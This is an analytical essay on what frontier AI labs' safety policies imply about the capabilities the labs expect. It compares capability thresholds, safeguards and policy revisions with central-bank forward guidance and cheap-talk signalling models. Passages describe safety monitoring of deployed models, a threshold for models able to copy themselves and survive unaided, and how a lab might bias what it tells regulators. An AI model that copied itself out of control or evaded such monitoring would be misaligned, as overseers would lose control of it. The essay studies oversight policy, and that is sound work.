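# What frontier AI labs' safety policies reveal about the capabilities they expect

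## What the safety policies contain and what it would mean to read a forecast in them

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then need. The best known are the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic (the maker of Claude), the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI (ChatGPT), and the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind (Gemini). They address extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

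The labs wrote these policies to manage risk, but to write one, a lab has to decide which dangers to cover and which protections to start building first. Those decisions depend partly on what it thinks its models will soon be able to do. An implied forecast is an expectation that a lab does not state but that would explain its wording, its dates or its spending. If outsiders could recover these forecasts reliably, they would learn how the people closest to AI development expect it to progress. However, other motives could often explain the same text.

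METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies as of December 2025 and compares them on nine points. All twelve companies describe protections for deployed models, some form of oversight and a way of revising the policy. Only nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, and only eight give conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover all nine points. The dangers the policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which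 AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so could speed up AI progress.

### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which a policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a typical example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests its models for this during development and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI requires security controls to prevent its theft and does not release it publicly until protections against misuse are in place. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether those protections are good enough, and the company's leadership makes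 the final decision.

The level above High is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out what protections would be adequate.

Protections of this sort are called safeguards, whether they guard against misuse, theft or the model's own misbehaviour. An if-then commitment links a threshold to a safeguard. It is a promise to act once a condition is met, and it sets no date. A lab can keep the promise without ever having to act, because the condition may never be met. A lab that expected the dangerous model in twenty years could therefore make the same commitment as one that expected it within the year.

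Google DeepMind's thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, work in much the same way. Anthropic's current policy is looser. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do in one column and what it recommends for the whole industry in another, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that form of commitment in February 2026, arguing that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others continued. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it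 would first have to acknowledge the change publicly.

### The versions and their dates

Anyone who wants to score a threshold as a forecast needs to know when the lab wrote it, and the labs rewrite often.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 Sep) | 2.0 (15 Oct) | 2.1 (31 Mar), 2.2 (14 May) | 3.0 (24 Feb), 3.1 (2 Apr), 3.2 (29 Apr), 3.3 (26 May), 3.4 (8 Jul) |
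| OpenAI | Beta (18 Dec) | – | 2 (15 Apr) | Rewrite announced (18 Aug) |
| Google DeepMind | – | 1.0 (17 May) | 2.0 (4 Feb), 3.0 (22 Sep) | 3.1 (17 Apr) |

Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in its policy, and Google DeepMind lists its own. OpenAI's dates need more explanation because some of the wording in its Preparedness Framework is older than the version it appears in. For example, the Critical threshold for biology has referred since 2023 to a new agent comparable to the most dangerous class on the American government's list, so reading that line as a judgement made in April 2025 would misdate it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing text dated back to 2023. That is only partly right, since the April 2025 version cut four risk levels to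 two thresholds and dropped a category. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging its newest model against the existing framework. A separate document from May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

### Why outsiders look for forecasts in them

Labs have information that nobody else does, because they test models months before the public sees them and know what they plan to train next. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era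 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "the signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress" to justify a broader approach to safety, but did not explain the signals. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models but removes sensitive details such as training methods. Since July 2026 it has had to show the complete text to at least 200 employees. Before then, it had to show it to all staff with regular clearance.

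There is also direct evidence that the labs meant forecasts to inform their policies. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to forecast how risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Lead time is the time a lab needs to build a safeguard before a model reaches the threshold that requires it. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic added a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change what its models could do. The labs have seldom put numerical forecasts in the policies themselves, so outsiders have to use the rest of the text to infer what the labs expect.

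A few readers have already looked for forecasts in these policies informally. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, inferred expectations from the titles alone: "Responsible Scaling Policy" implies that models will keep growing, and "Preparedness Framework" implies that the company must be ready as its models approach artificial general intelligence. The titles are suggestive but weak evidence, because they were chosen in 2023 and can't reflect any later change of mind. Other commentators have focused more on whether the promises are binding. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) concluded that the new text was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. This matters for forecasting too, because a lab has less reason to think hard about when it will have to act on a promise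 that barely constrains it.

### Thresholds, dates and spending

The level at which a lab sets its thresholds reflects its view of danger more than its view of timing. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR quotes, says it traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum ability the path requires. That procedure doesn't depend on when the ability will arrive. Labs also change thresholds for reasons unrelated to progress. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided to a checkpoint, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it first described, did not require the stronger safeguards.

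The amount of detail a policy gives about a capability threshold may reveal more than how high the threshold is. In April 2025 OpenAI described its safeguards for the High threshold at length in an appendix, but for Critical it wrote only that development must halt until it had specified safeguards. The natural reading is that OpenAI expected to need the High safeguards soon and the Critical ones later. It is also possible that nobody at OpenAI knew what Critical safeguards would look like.

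Deletions are even harder to interpret. The 2023 framework had a category for persuasion, whose top level was a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025. It said persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, which require among other things that a risk be measurable and that its harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI could still expect a capability that fails those criteria, so the removal does not show that it stopped expecting such a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason for the removal unconvincing.

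If-then commitments contain no dates, which would be better evidence of what labs expect, but the older policies do set intervals between tests. Anthropic at first required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened this to six, while keeping a separate trigger for large increases in computing power. Anthropic said it made the change because quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, though a longer interval could also mean that a lab expects slower progress. According to its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company had also recently missed one of those deadlines by three days. Since February 2026 it has also published a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

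Spending on safeguards is harder to dismiss, because it uses engineers and computing power that a lab could have put into its next product. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its teams were already building its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although by its own account none of its models had reached the thresholds that would require them. The plans included filters that scan prompts and answers in real time, and fake model weights left as bait for intruders. The start date is the most informative part of such a project. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and a lab begins in October, the lab is acting as if its models could reach the threshold by the following July. It may not think this likely, since a careful lab prepares for the early end of the range, so the start date is better evidence of the earliest plausible arrival than of the most probable one.

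Some of the resources labs put into safeguards do not reflect a forecast of future capabilities. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. That is a large amount, but OpenAI was using it to monitor models it already had.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the difficulty in reading these policies comes from confusing "this could happen", "we expect this", "we plan to build this" and "we would do this if it happened". The labs make all four kinds of statement, sometimes within a few pages of each other.

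Before OpenAI tracks a category of risk, it asks whether the risk is "plausible", which it defines as being able to identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm. This is a low bar, because it requires only that the harm could happen, and events can't prove that wrong. The same document also contains a forecast. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was on the cusp of systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Events can prove this wrong if someone first specifies how long "soon" is.

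Plans also differ from forecasts. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 of deploying "models like Astra, and those that follow", it was saying that it intended to keep building models. A lab can plan a training run without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. It can also expect a dangerous ability to appear first in a competitor's model.

The promise to halt development at Critical is conditional, as is Anthropic's promise to delay its own work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Neither company gives a probability that its condition will be met. Economists draw a similar distinction in central bank statements between Delphic guidance, which forecasts what the bank will probably do, and Odyssean guidance, which commits the bank to a course of action.

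Conditional promises can carry some information about expectations, because nobody writes contingency plans for everything. Anthropic prepared for a world in which one developer pauses and the rest carry on because this looked "likely enough", though it had not yet happened. How likely an outcome must be to justify preparing for it depends on the expected harm and the cost of preventing it. Let *a* be the probability that a model reaches a threshold, *h* the probability that an unprotected model at that level then causes a disaster, *L* the loss from the disaster and *C* the cost of a safeguard that would prevent it. Building the safeguard is worthwhile if *a* × *h* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *a* is greater than *C* / (*h* × *L*).

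Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million, and a model that reached the threshold without it would have a one in ten chance of causing a $200 billion loss, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. On these invented figures, a lab should build the safeguard if it puts the probability of reaching the threshold above 0.5%, or above 5% if it counts only a tenth of the loss as its own. In either case, the spending shows that the lab thinks it could reach the threshold, but not that it expects to. A written promise costs far less than $100 million, so a far lower probability is enough to justify one.

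## How economists extract expectations from central bank guidance

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, influences the economy by setting a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its rate-setting committee publishes a statement after each of its eight scheduled meetings a year, and often hints at what it will do at later meetings. Economists call these hints forward guidance. Investors stand to gain or lose large sums depending on them, so there is plenty of data on how people interpret them.

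### The reaction function

A reaction function is the rule by which an institution's actions depend on the conditions it observes. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, write the Fed's as

*i* = *f*(*X*) + *ε*

Here *i* is the interest rate, *X* is the state of the economy, *f* is the Fed's usual way of responding to it, and *ε* is a one-off departure from that response. Someone who knew *f* could work backwards from a hint about future interest rates to the Fed's forecast of the economy. Otherwise, a hint that rates will stay low for longer is ambiguous, because the Fed may expect a weaker economy than investors do, or it may have become more tolerant of inflation.

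Economists estimate *f* from the central bank's past behaviour. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) fitted a simple rule to the years 1996 to 2007. The interest rate that investors expected a year ahead typically differed from the rule by only 9 basis points (0.09 percentage points), so investors had evidently learned the Fed's habits. Campbell and his co-authors note that such dependable behaviour is "observationally equivalent" to a commitment, meaning that an outsider who sees only what the Fed does can't tell whether it has bound itself or is simply consistent.

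For an AI lab, *X* is what its models can do, and *f* is how much protection the lab thinks a given ability calls for. A lab that starts building stronger safeguards may have raised its forecast of *X*, or it may have kept the same forecast and become more cautious.

### Forecasts and promises

By the end of 2008 the Fed had cut its target almost to zero and could go no lower, so it relied more on guidance. That December the committee said it expected rates to stay exceptionally low "for some time". It changed this to "an extended period" in March 2009, "at least through mid-2013" in August 2011, and "late 2014" in January 2012.

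When the Fed said "late 2014", it might have been forecasting an economy so weak that its usual rule would keep rates near zero until then anyway, or promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. Campbell and colleagues called the first kind of guidance Delphic, after the Greek oracle, and the second Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. "Late 2014" is a promise only if the Fed's usual rule, its reaction function, would have led it to raise rates earlier given the same economic forecast.

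*The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, by Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, describes two ways people can interpret guidance that rates will stay low for longer. If they take it as bad news about the economy, they expect less activity and lower inflation. If they take it as a promise of extra stimulus, they expect more activity and higher inflation. A reader who assumes the wrong interpretation can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

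A central bank may be tempted to break this sort of promise. A promise of low rates in 2014 helps by encouraging people to borrow and invest in 2012. By 2014, the Fed already has that benefit and would rather go back to fighting inflation as usual. It cannot bind itself in advance, so it must rely on its reputation. A lab that promises to pause development is in a similar position, because it gains trust when it makes the promise but faces the drawbacks of pausing only later.

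Charles Evans, one of the paper's authors, was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and regularly attended the committee's meetings. He and his coauthors admit in a footnote that it was tempting "just to ask him" what the committee meant, but they chose to use only public information. This puts them in much the same position as someone reading a lab's safety policy.

### Measuring a surprise

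Investors learn nothing new from an announcement that everyone expected, so economists try to isolate the unexpected part. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) did this for 138 Fed announcements between January 1990 and December 2004, using federal funds futures. These contracts pay out according to the average federal funds rate in a given month, so their price shows what rate investors expect. The paper measured the surprise as the change in price from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after.

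In June 2003, for example, the Fed cut its target by a quarter of a point. Many investors had hoped for half a point, so the cut counts as a surprise *increase* of 13 basis points.

The measurement window has to be short because other news moves prices too. On 4 September 1992, the government published a very weak employment report at 8:30 a.m., and investors immediately expected a rate cut. They learned of the Fed's cut at 11:30. The cut looks like a surprise of 22 basis points when measured over the whole day, but the surprise was zero in the half-hour around the announcement.

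The study then tested whether one number per announcement was enough to describe how markets reacted. The test rejected one number but not two. The first number, the target factor, measures surprises in the current interest rate. The second, the path factor, measures everything that changes expected rates over the coming year without changing the current rate. The path factor mostly reflects the Fed's wording. Nine of its ten largest values fell on days when the Fed issued a statement, and it accounted for 75% to 90% of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year government bond yields.

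On 28 January 2004, the Fed left its target unchanged, as expected, but replaced a statement that it could keep rates low "for a considerable period" with one that it could "be patient". Two-year yields rose by 20 basis points in half an hour and five-year yields by 25, the biggest moves around any announcement in fourteen years of data. This supports close reading of institutional texts, at least where the institution chooses its words carefully and knows that outsiders will compare each version with the last.

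### Whether announcements reveal private information

A change in market prices after a Fed announcement shows that investors learned something, which could be about the Fed's intentions or about the economy. The announcement revealed the Fed's forecast only if they learned about the economy.

The case for a leak begins with evidence that the Fed had something to leak. Its staff prepare a confidential economic forecast before each meeting, which the Fed releases after five years. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared these forecasts, from 1965 to 1991, with three sets of commercial ones. They estimated

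*E* = *α* + *β* × *C*

where *E* is the error in the commercial inflation forecast and *C* is the Fed's forecast minus the commercial one. If the Fed knew nothing extra, *β* would be zero. For forecasts beyond the current quarter it usually came out between 1 and 1.5. A *β* of 1 means that when the Fed forecast inflation a point higher than the commercial forecasters did, inflation on average turned out a point higher than they had expected. Someone holding both forecasts would have done best to throw the commercial one away.

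Romer and Romer also found signs that the commercial forecasters drew on the Fed's actions. When the Fed raised its interest rate target by one percentage point, the forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since higher rates should eventually reduce inflation.

In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, revised until 2018), Nakamura and Steinsson combined this idea with the half-hour window. They compared surprises in Fed announcements from 1995 to 2014 with changes in Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasting teams. The forecasters raised their growth forecasts by about 1.01 percentage points for each percentage point of surprise tightening (standard error 0.32, 120 observations), even though higher rates should slow growth. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that forecasters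 took a rate increase as a sign that the Fed thought the economy was strong. In their model, about two-thirds of the movement in inflation-adjusted interest rates came from changed beliefs about the economy, and a third from tighter policy.

Campbell and colleagues had similarly found that, between 1994 and 2007, a one-point surprise in the expected path of interest rates led forecasters to lower their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters by 0.16 to 0.19 points. A follow-up paper, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), attributed these puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance.

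Bauer and Swanson gave a simpler explanation. The Blue Chip survey takes place in the first days of the month, while the Fed's announcements come on average around the seventeenth. A lot of economic news arrives in between, including the employment report. If the news is good, forecasters raise their growth forecasts and the Fed raises rates, so forecasts and rates rise together even if the forecasters ignore the Fed.

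They first repeated Nakamura and Steinsson's analysis and got nearly the same result, a rise of 0.92 points in the growth forecast per point of surprise tightening. Extending the data to 1990–2019 weakened the effect to 0.33. When they also accounted for ten measures of economic news, including employment, inflation and share prices, a one-point surprise tightening went with a fall of 0.59 points in the forecast, as standard theory predicts.

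There is an obvious objection to this. Investors had already seen the employment report when the half-hour window opened, so it should not have affected the surprise. Bauer and Swanson's answer is that investors knew the news but underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to it. Let *x* be the strength of the economy, *a* the Fed's true responsiveness and *â* what investors believe it to be. The surprise is then

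(*a* − *â*) × *x* + *ε*

Suppose the economy is 2 points above normal, and the Fed raises interest rates by 0.5 points for each of those points, but investors expect it to raise them by only 0.3 for each. The Fed will raise rates by 1 point when investors expected 0.6, so its decision will surprise them by 0.4 points even though they knew as much about the economy as the Fed did.

Bauer and Swanson also surveyed all 52 forecasting teams in the Blue Chip panel in July 2019, and 36 replied. If the Fed unexpectedly raised rates, 18 said they would lower their growth forecasts, 13 would leave them unchanged, and 5 said it depended on other factors. None would routinely raise them. Forecasters sell their forecasts and may not like to admit that they copy the Fed, so I put less weight on these answers than on a comparison of the forecasts themselves. From 1990 to 2013, the Fed's staff and the Blue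 Chip panel were about equally accurate. Both had a typical error of 0.42 points for unemployment, and for growth the Fed's was 1.64 points and the panel's was 1.60. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, had already found that the Fed's advantage measured by Romer and Romer weakened after 1991.

Bauer and Swanson's argument is more convincing for recent decades, although they grant that a small information effect could remain. The Fed has almost no data that private economists lack, so any advantage it has must come from better analysis. AI labs do have such data, from testing models before release, so their announcements could reveal more than the Fed's do.

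The warning about shared news still applies. If a competitor releases a model that is unexpectedly good at hacking, outside forecasters will shorten their timelines, and a lab may tighten its cyber safeguards the following week. The change would seem to reveal the lab's private forecast, although the lab was only reacting to public news. A policy provides new information only if it goes beyond what well-informed outsiders believed the day before the lab published it.

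### Two unemployment thresholds

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the calendar date in its guidance with a threshold, so the two can be checked against each other. It said it expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment remained above 6.5%, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable (Federal Reserve, 2012). Evans had proposed a similar rule the year before, with limits of 7% for unemployment and 3% for inflation.

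Total Investor's *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%* (2012) reported that the latest unemployment rate was 7.7%. The Fed had previously said that rates would stay low at least through mid-2015. It described the new thresholds as "consistent with its earlier date-based guidance", and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, still expected low rates until at least that date, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Fed to Link Interest, Jobless Rates* (2012). Together these statements imply a forecast. If the Fed expected unemployment to fall from 7.7% in November 2012 to 6.5% in mid-2015, it expected a fall of just under half a percentage point a year.

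The Bank of England followed on 7 August 2013, under its new governor, Mark Carney. It said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%, subject to conditions on inflation and financial stability. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank's forecasts implied it would not reach 7% until 2016.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 12 December 2012 | 7 August 2013 |
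| Unemployment at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected date of reaching it | About mid-2015 | 2016 |
| Unemployment first below it | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| First rise in interest rates | 16 December 2015 | 2 November 2017 |

Both banks badly underestimated how fast unemployment would fall. In America it fell by about one percentage point a year, twice the implied rate, and passed the threshold more than a year early. In Britain, figures published in January 2014, less than six months after the announcement, showed that it had fallen to 7.1% in the three months to November 2013. British employers were hiring quickly while output per worker barely grew, so a modest recovery created far more jobs than the Bank had expected.

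Neither bank raised rates when unemployment reached the threshold. The Bank of England replaced its guidance in February 2014 with a broader set of measures of spare capacity in the economy. The Fed dropped its threshold that March, with unemployment at 6.7%, and waited until December 2015 to raise rates. The Bank of England's next rate change was a cut to 0.25% in August 2016, after the Brexit referendum. It reversed that cut in November 2017 and did not raise rates above 0.5% until August 2018.

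Neither bank broke its commitment, because "at least" allowed both to wait. But the two forecasts within each threshold differed greatly in accuracy. The Fed's unemployment forecast was off by more than a year, while its interest rate forecast was off by only about six months, since mid-2015 was the earliest date it had given for a rise. Someone who inferred the date of the first rise from the falling unemployment rate would have done worse than someone who relied on the old calendar date. Scoring a threshold therefore requires checking separately when the condition was met and when the institution acted.

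A lab's threshold is also a deadline, unlike a central bank's. The Fed said it would not raise interest rates before unemployment fell to 6.5%, so it was still free to wait if unemployment got there early. A safety policy requires safeguards to be in place by the time a model reaches the threshold, so a lab whose model gets there two years early may not have them ready.

### A procedure for safety policies

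To decode a safety policy in the same spirit, a reader needs to establish four things:

1. The threshold, including how the lab decides whether a model has reached it.
2. The lead time for the safeguard.
3. The deadline, which is the date by which the lab has said, or acted as if, the safeguard must be ready.
4. The penalty the lab would suffer if the model reached the threshold first.

Subtracting the lead time from the deadline gives the latest date on which the lab could start. A lab that starts much earlier is leaving a margin in case progress is faster than expected or the building project overruns. If it starts later, it either does not expect to need the safeguard by the deadline or is not taking the deadline seriously. Some policies and roadmaps give dates, but more often the reader must infer them from hiring, announcements or the timing of the work.

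The penalty determines how much the preparation reveals. Let *p* be the probability that a model reaches the threshold before a lab that delayed would have its safeguard ready. Let *c* be the cost of preparing now, and *L* the loss that preparation would avoid. As in the earlier calculation for a disaster, preparing is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss from waiting:

*c* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*

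Here, though, *L* can include any loss the lab would suffer by being late. A lab that has to hold back a finished model until its safeguards are ready loses money even if nobody would have misused the model.

A hypothetical lab plans to finish a model in September. It may need a safeguard that takes four months to build and costs $10 million if work starts in May. If the lab waits for the September tests and the model has reached the threshold, it must delay the release by four months, losing $180 million in sales and spending $20 million to build the safeguard in a hurry. So *c* is $10 million, *L* is $200 million, and *c*/*L* is 5%. The lab should start in May even if it thinks there is a 95% chance that it will never need the safeguard.

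An outsider who saw the lab start work in May could infer only that *p* is above 5%. It might be 6% or 90%, so the work doesn't show that the lab expected the model to be dangerous.

Expensive preparations reveal more. If the safeguard had cost $100 million and the loss were the same, only a lab that put *p* above 50% would have built it. Declining to prepare sets an upper limit on *p*. Suppose reaching the same threshold would cause a separate loss of $200 million, and the lab declines to spend $100 million to prevent it. Then *p* is below 50%, and combined with the lab's decision to build the original safeguard, this puts *p* between 5% and 50%.

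In practice outsiders rarely know *L*. If they know only that it is between $50 million and $1 billion, then spending $10 million implies a minimum probability of between 1% and 20%. A lab may also have reasons to prepare other than avoiding a loss. Let *b* be what the lab gains from the safeguard even if no model ever reaches the threshold, such as business from customers who care about security. The bound then falls to (*c* − *b*)/*L*. If *b* is $6 million in the example, the minimum is 2%, and if it is $10 million or more, the spending implies nothing about what the lab expects. Most of the argument over any particular safeguard will be about the size of *b*.

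### Where the analogy fails

Federal funds futures pay out based on the interest rate that the Fed controls, but no heavily traded contract pays out when an AI lab's model reaches a capability threshold. Share prices are a poor substitute. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose value also depends on advertising, cloud computing and much else. A lab may also publish a safety document at the same time as a new model, and measuring price changes over a half-hour window can't separate the effects of the two. Without a market price, there is also no good record of what outsiders expected beforehand, so it is harder to tell whether a policy surprised anyone.

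The labs also build what they forecast. Central banks influence unemployment slowly, through the decisions of millions of employers, whereas a lab directly decides how much computing power to use, what data to train on and when to start. If it expects a model to reach a threshold in March, it can put off the training run until June. An outsider would then think the forecast had failed, when the lab had changed its plans, perhaps because it believed the forecast.

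There are also far fewer lab policies to study than central bank announcements. Gürkaynak and colleagues had 138 announcements, and Bauer and Swanson had 217 months that included an announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 15 versions of their policies between September 2023 and July 2026, some with only small changes. Even with 120 observations and precise market data, economists disagreed about whether a surprise rate increase raises or lowers growth forecasts. Fifteen documents from three companies can't support that kind of statistical analysis, so researchers have to judge each one individually, considering what else was going on when the lab wrote it.

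Finally, labs decide for themselves whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Government statisticians publish the unemployment rate on a fixed monthly timetable, using a method that the central bank does not control, so everyone could see when it passed 6.5%. A lab defines the dangerous ability, chooses and runs the tests, and judges the results. It may also apply a threshold's safeguards without establishing that the model has reached it, as OpenAI did with Astra. Outsiders can therefore score only the date of the lab's decision, which may come before or after the model reaches the threshold.

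## Why a lab might say something other than what it expects

The calculations above assume that a lab's deadlines and spending reflect what it believes. But a lab knows that regulators, investors and competitors will read its policy and act on it, so it may expect one thing and write another. Economists have worked out when a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the outcome. They distinguish cheap talk, which a speaker loses nothing by saying and nobody can enforce or check, from costly signals, which are informative because a party with different beliefs or intentions would lose too much by sending them.

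### How bias limits what words can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a choice that affects them both. The sender can send any message, true or false, without a direct penalty.

Take a lab that knows when its models will gain some dangerous ability, and a regulator that knows only that the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 15 years. The regulator wants new rules to start at time *t*, when the ability arrives. The lab wants rules too, since a disaster would hurt it as well, but it would like them to start somewhat later, at *t* + *b*. The gap *b* is the lab's bias. If the rules start at time *a*, the losses are

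regulator: (*a* − *t*)²

lab: (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

My numbers are invented, but Wolitzky (2024) works through the same mathematics in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT.

Suppose the bias is nine months. If the regulator believed whatever date the lab gave, the lab would add nine months to the true date. The regulator would learn to subtract nine months, the lab would then add eighteen, and so on, so the regulator could not believe any exact date. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) describes the same spiral between a bank and its regulator.

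The lab can still credibly say whether the date falls in the next two years, two to seven years from now, or seven to fifteen. The regulator will then start the rules in the middle of that period, after 1, 4.5 or 11 years. A lab that expects the ability in exactly two years would like the rules to start after 2.75 years. That is 1.75 years away from both 1 and 4.5, so the lab is indifferent between the first two messages. A lab that expects the ability sooner prefers to say "the next two years", and one that expects it slightly later prefers to say "two to seven", so neither has a reason to lie.

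The same indifference has to hold at every boundary, so each period is 4*b* longer than the one before it. Here 4*b* is three years, so the periods last two, five and eight years. *N* periods fit into a range of length *R* only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than *R*, so a larger bias allows fewer messages.

| Lab's bias | Most periods it can credibly distinguish | Boundaries, in years from now |
|---|---|---|
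| 6 months | 4 | 0.75, 3.5 and 8.25 |
| 9 months | 3 | 2 and 7 |
| 2 years | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 years 9 months or more | 1 | None |

In the last row, the regulator learns nothing from what the lab says. In the other rows, the lab can be more precise about early dates than late ones. The lab wants the regulator to wait, so the regulator has little reason to doubt it when it says the ability is close. If a lab instead wanted to sound closer to powerful AI than it was, its most precise statements would be about distant dates.

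The table gives the most that a lab could convey. There is always another equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which the reader ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to make any of them informative. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, also explains that babbling is the only equilibrium unless the two sides have some interest in common and senders who know different things want different responses. Most reassurances about safety fail the second condition. Every lab would like the public to think its models are safe, whether or not they are, so the public learns nothing from a bare statement that they are safe.

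### Why a vague statement may be the believable one

In *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, Stein (1989) used this model to explain why central banks are so often imprecise. In his version, the Fed has a private target for the exchange rate and wants investors to expect a monetary expansion twice as large as the one it is planning. Investors know this, so they would not believe an exact figure. They can believe a range if the Fed has only a few to choose from, because the Fed could then lie only by naming the wrong range, which would push expectations further than it wants.

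Conlon objects in *Can the government talk cheap?* that nothing limits the Fed to those few ranges. In the earlier example, a lab that ought to say "two to seven years" could say "three to seven" and gain six months. It will refrain only if an unfamiliar range would make the regulator change its beliefs sharply in a way the lab doesn't want, and Conlon finds such jumps implausible.

A safety policy is less open to this objection than a speech is. Once OpenAI has published two thresholds, it must rate each model as below High, High or Critical, with no option for slightly below High. Fixed categories rule out small lies about a particular model, but a lab can still rewrite the categories, which is one reason to follow changes between versions closely.

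A lab may also be vague for innocent reasons. Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, model a central bank that is unsure of its own forecasts and predict that it will speak more precisely when it is more confident. Internal Fed documents and newspaper coverage largely fit that prediction. A bank may also be vague because it worries about how markets will react. According to Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026), bond markets between 1994 and 2025 reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its systems would "soon" create a meaningful risk of severe harm, it may have been uncertain, cautious or unable to say anything more precise that outsiders would believe, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

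### What makes a signal costly

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains why some actions are more convincing than words. Employers cannot see which applicants are skilled. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $200,000, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to losing $100,000 for a skilled worker and $300,000 for an unskilled one. Only skilled workers will get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of skill even if students learn nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to losing $100,000 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers could not use it to identify skilled workers. A high cost therefore makes an action convincing only if the action is less worthwhile for the people the audience is trying to rule out.

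A safeguard costs about the same to build whatever the lab believes, but it is worth more to a lab that expects to need it. Spending on safeguards can therefore signal, in Spence's sense, that a lab expects to need them, unless the safeguards would pay for themselves anyway.

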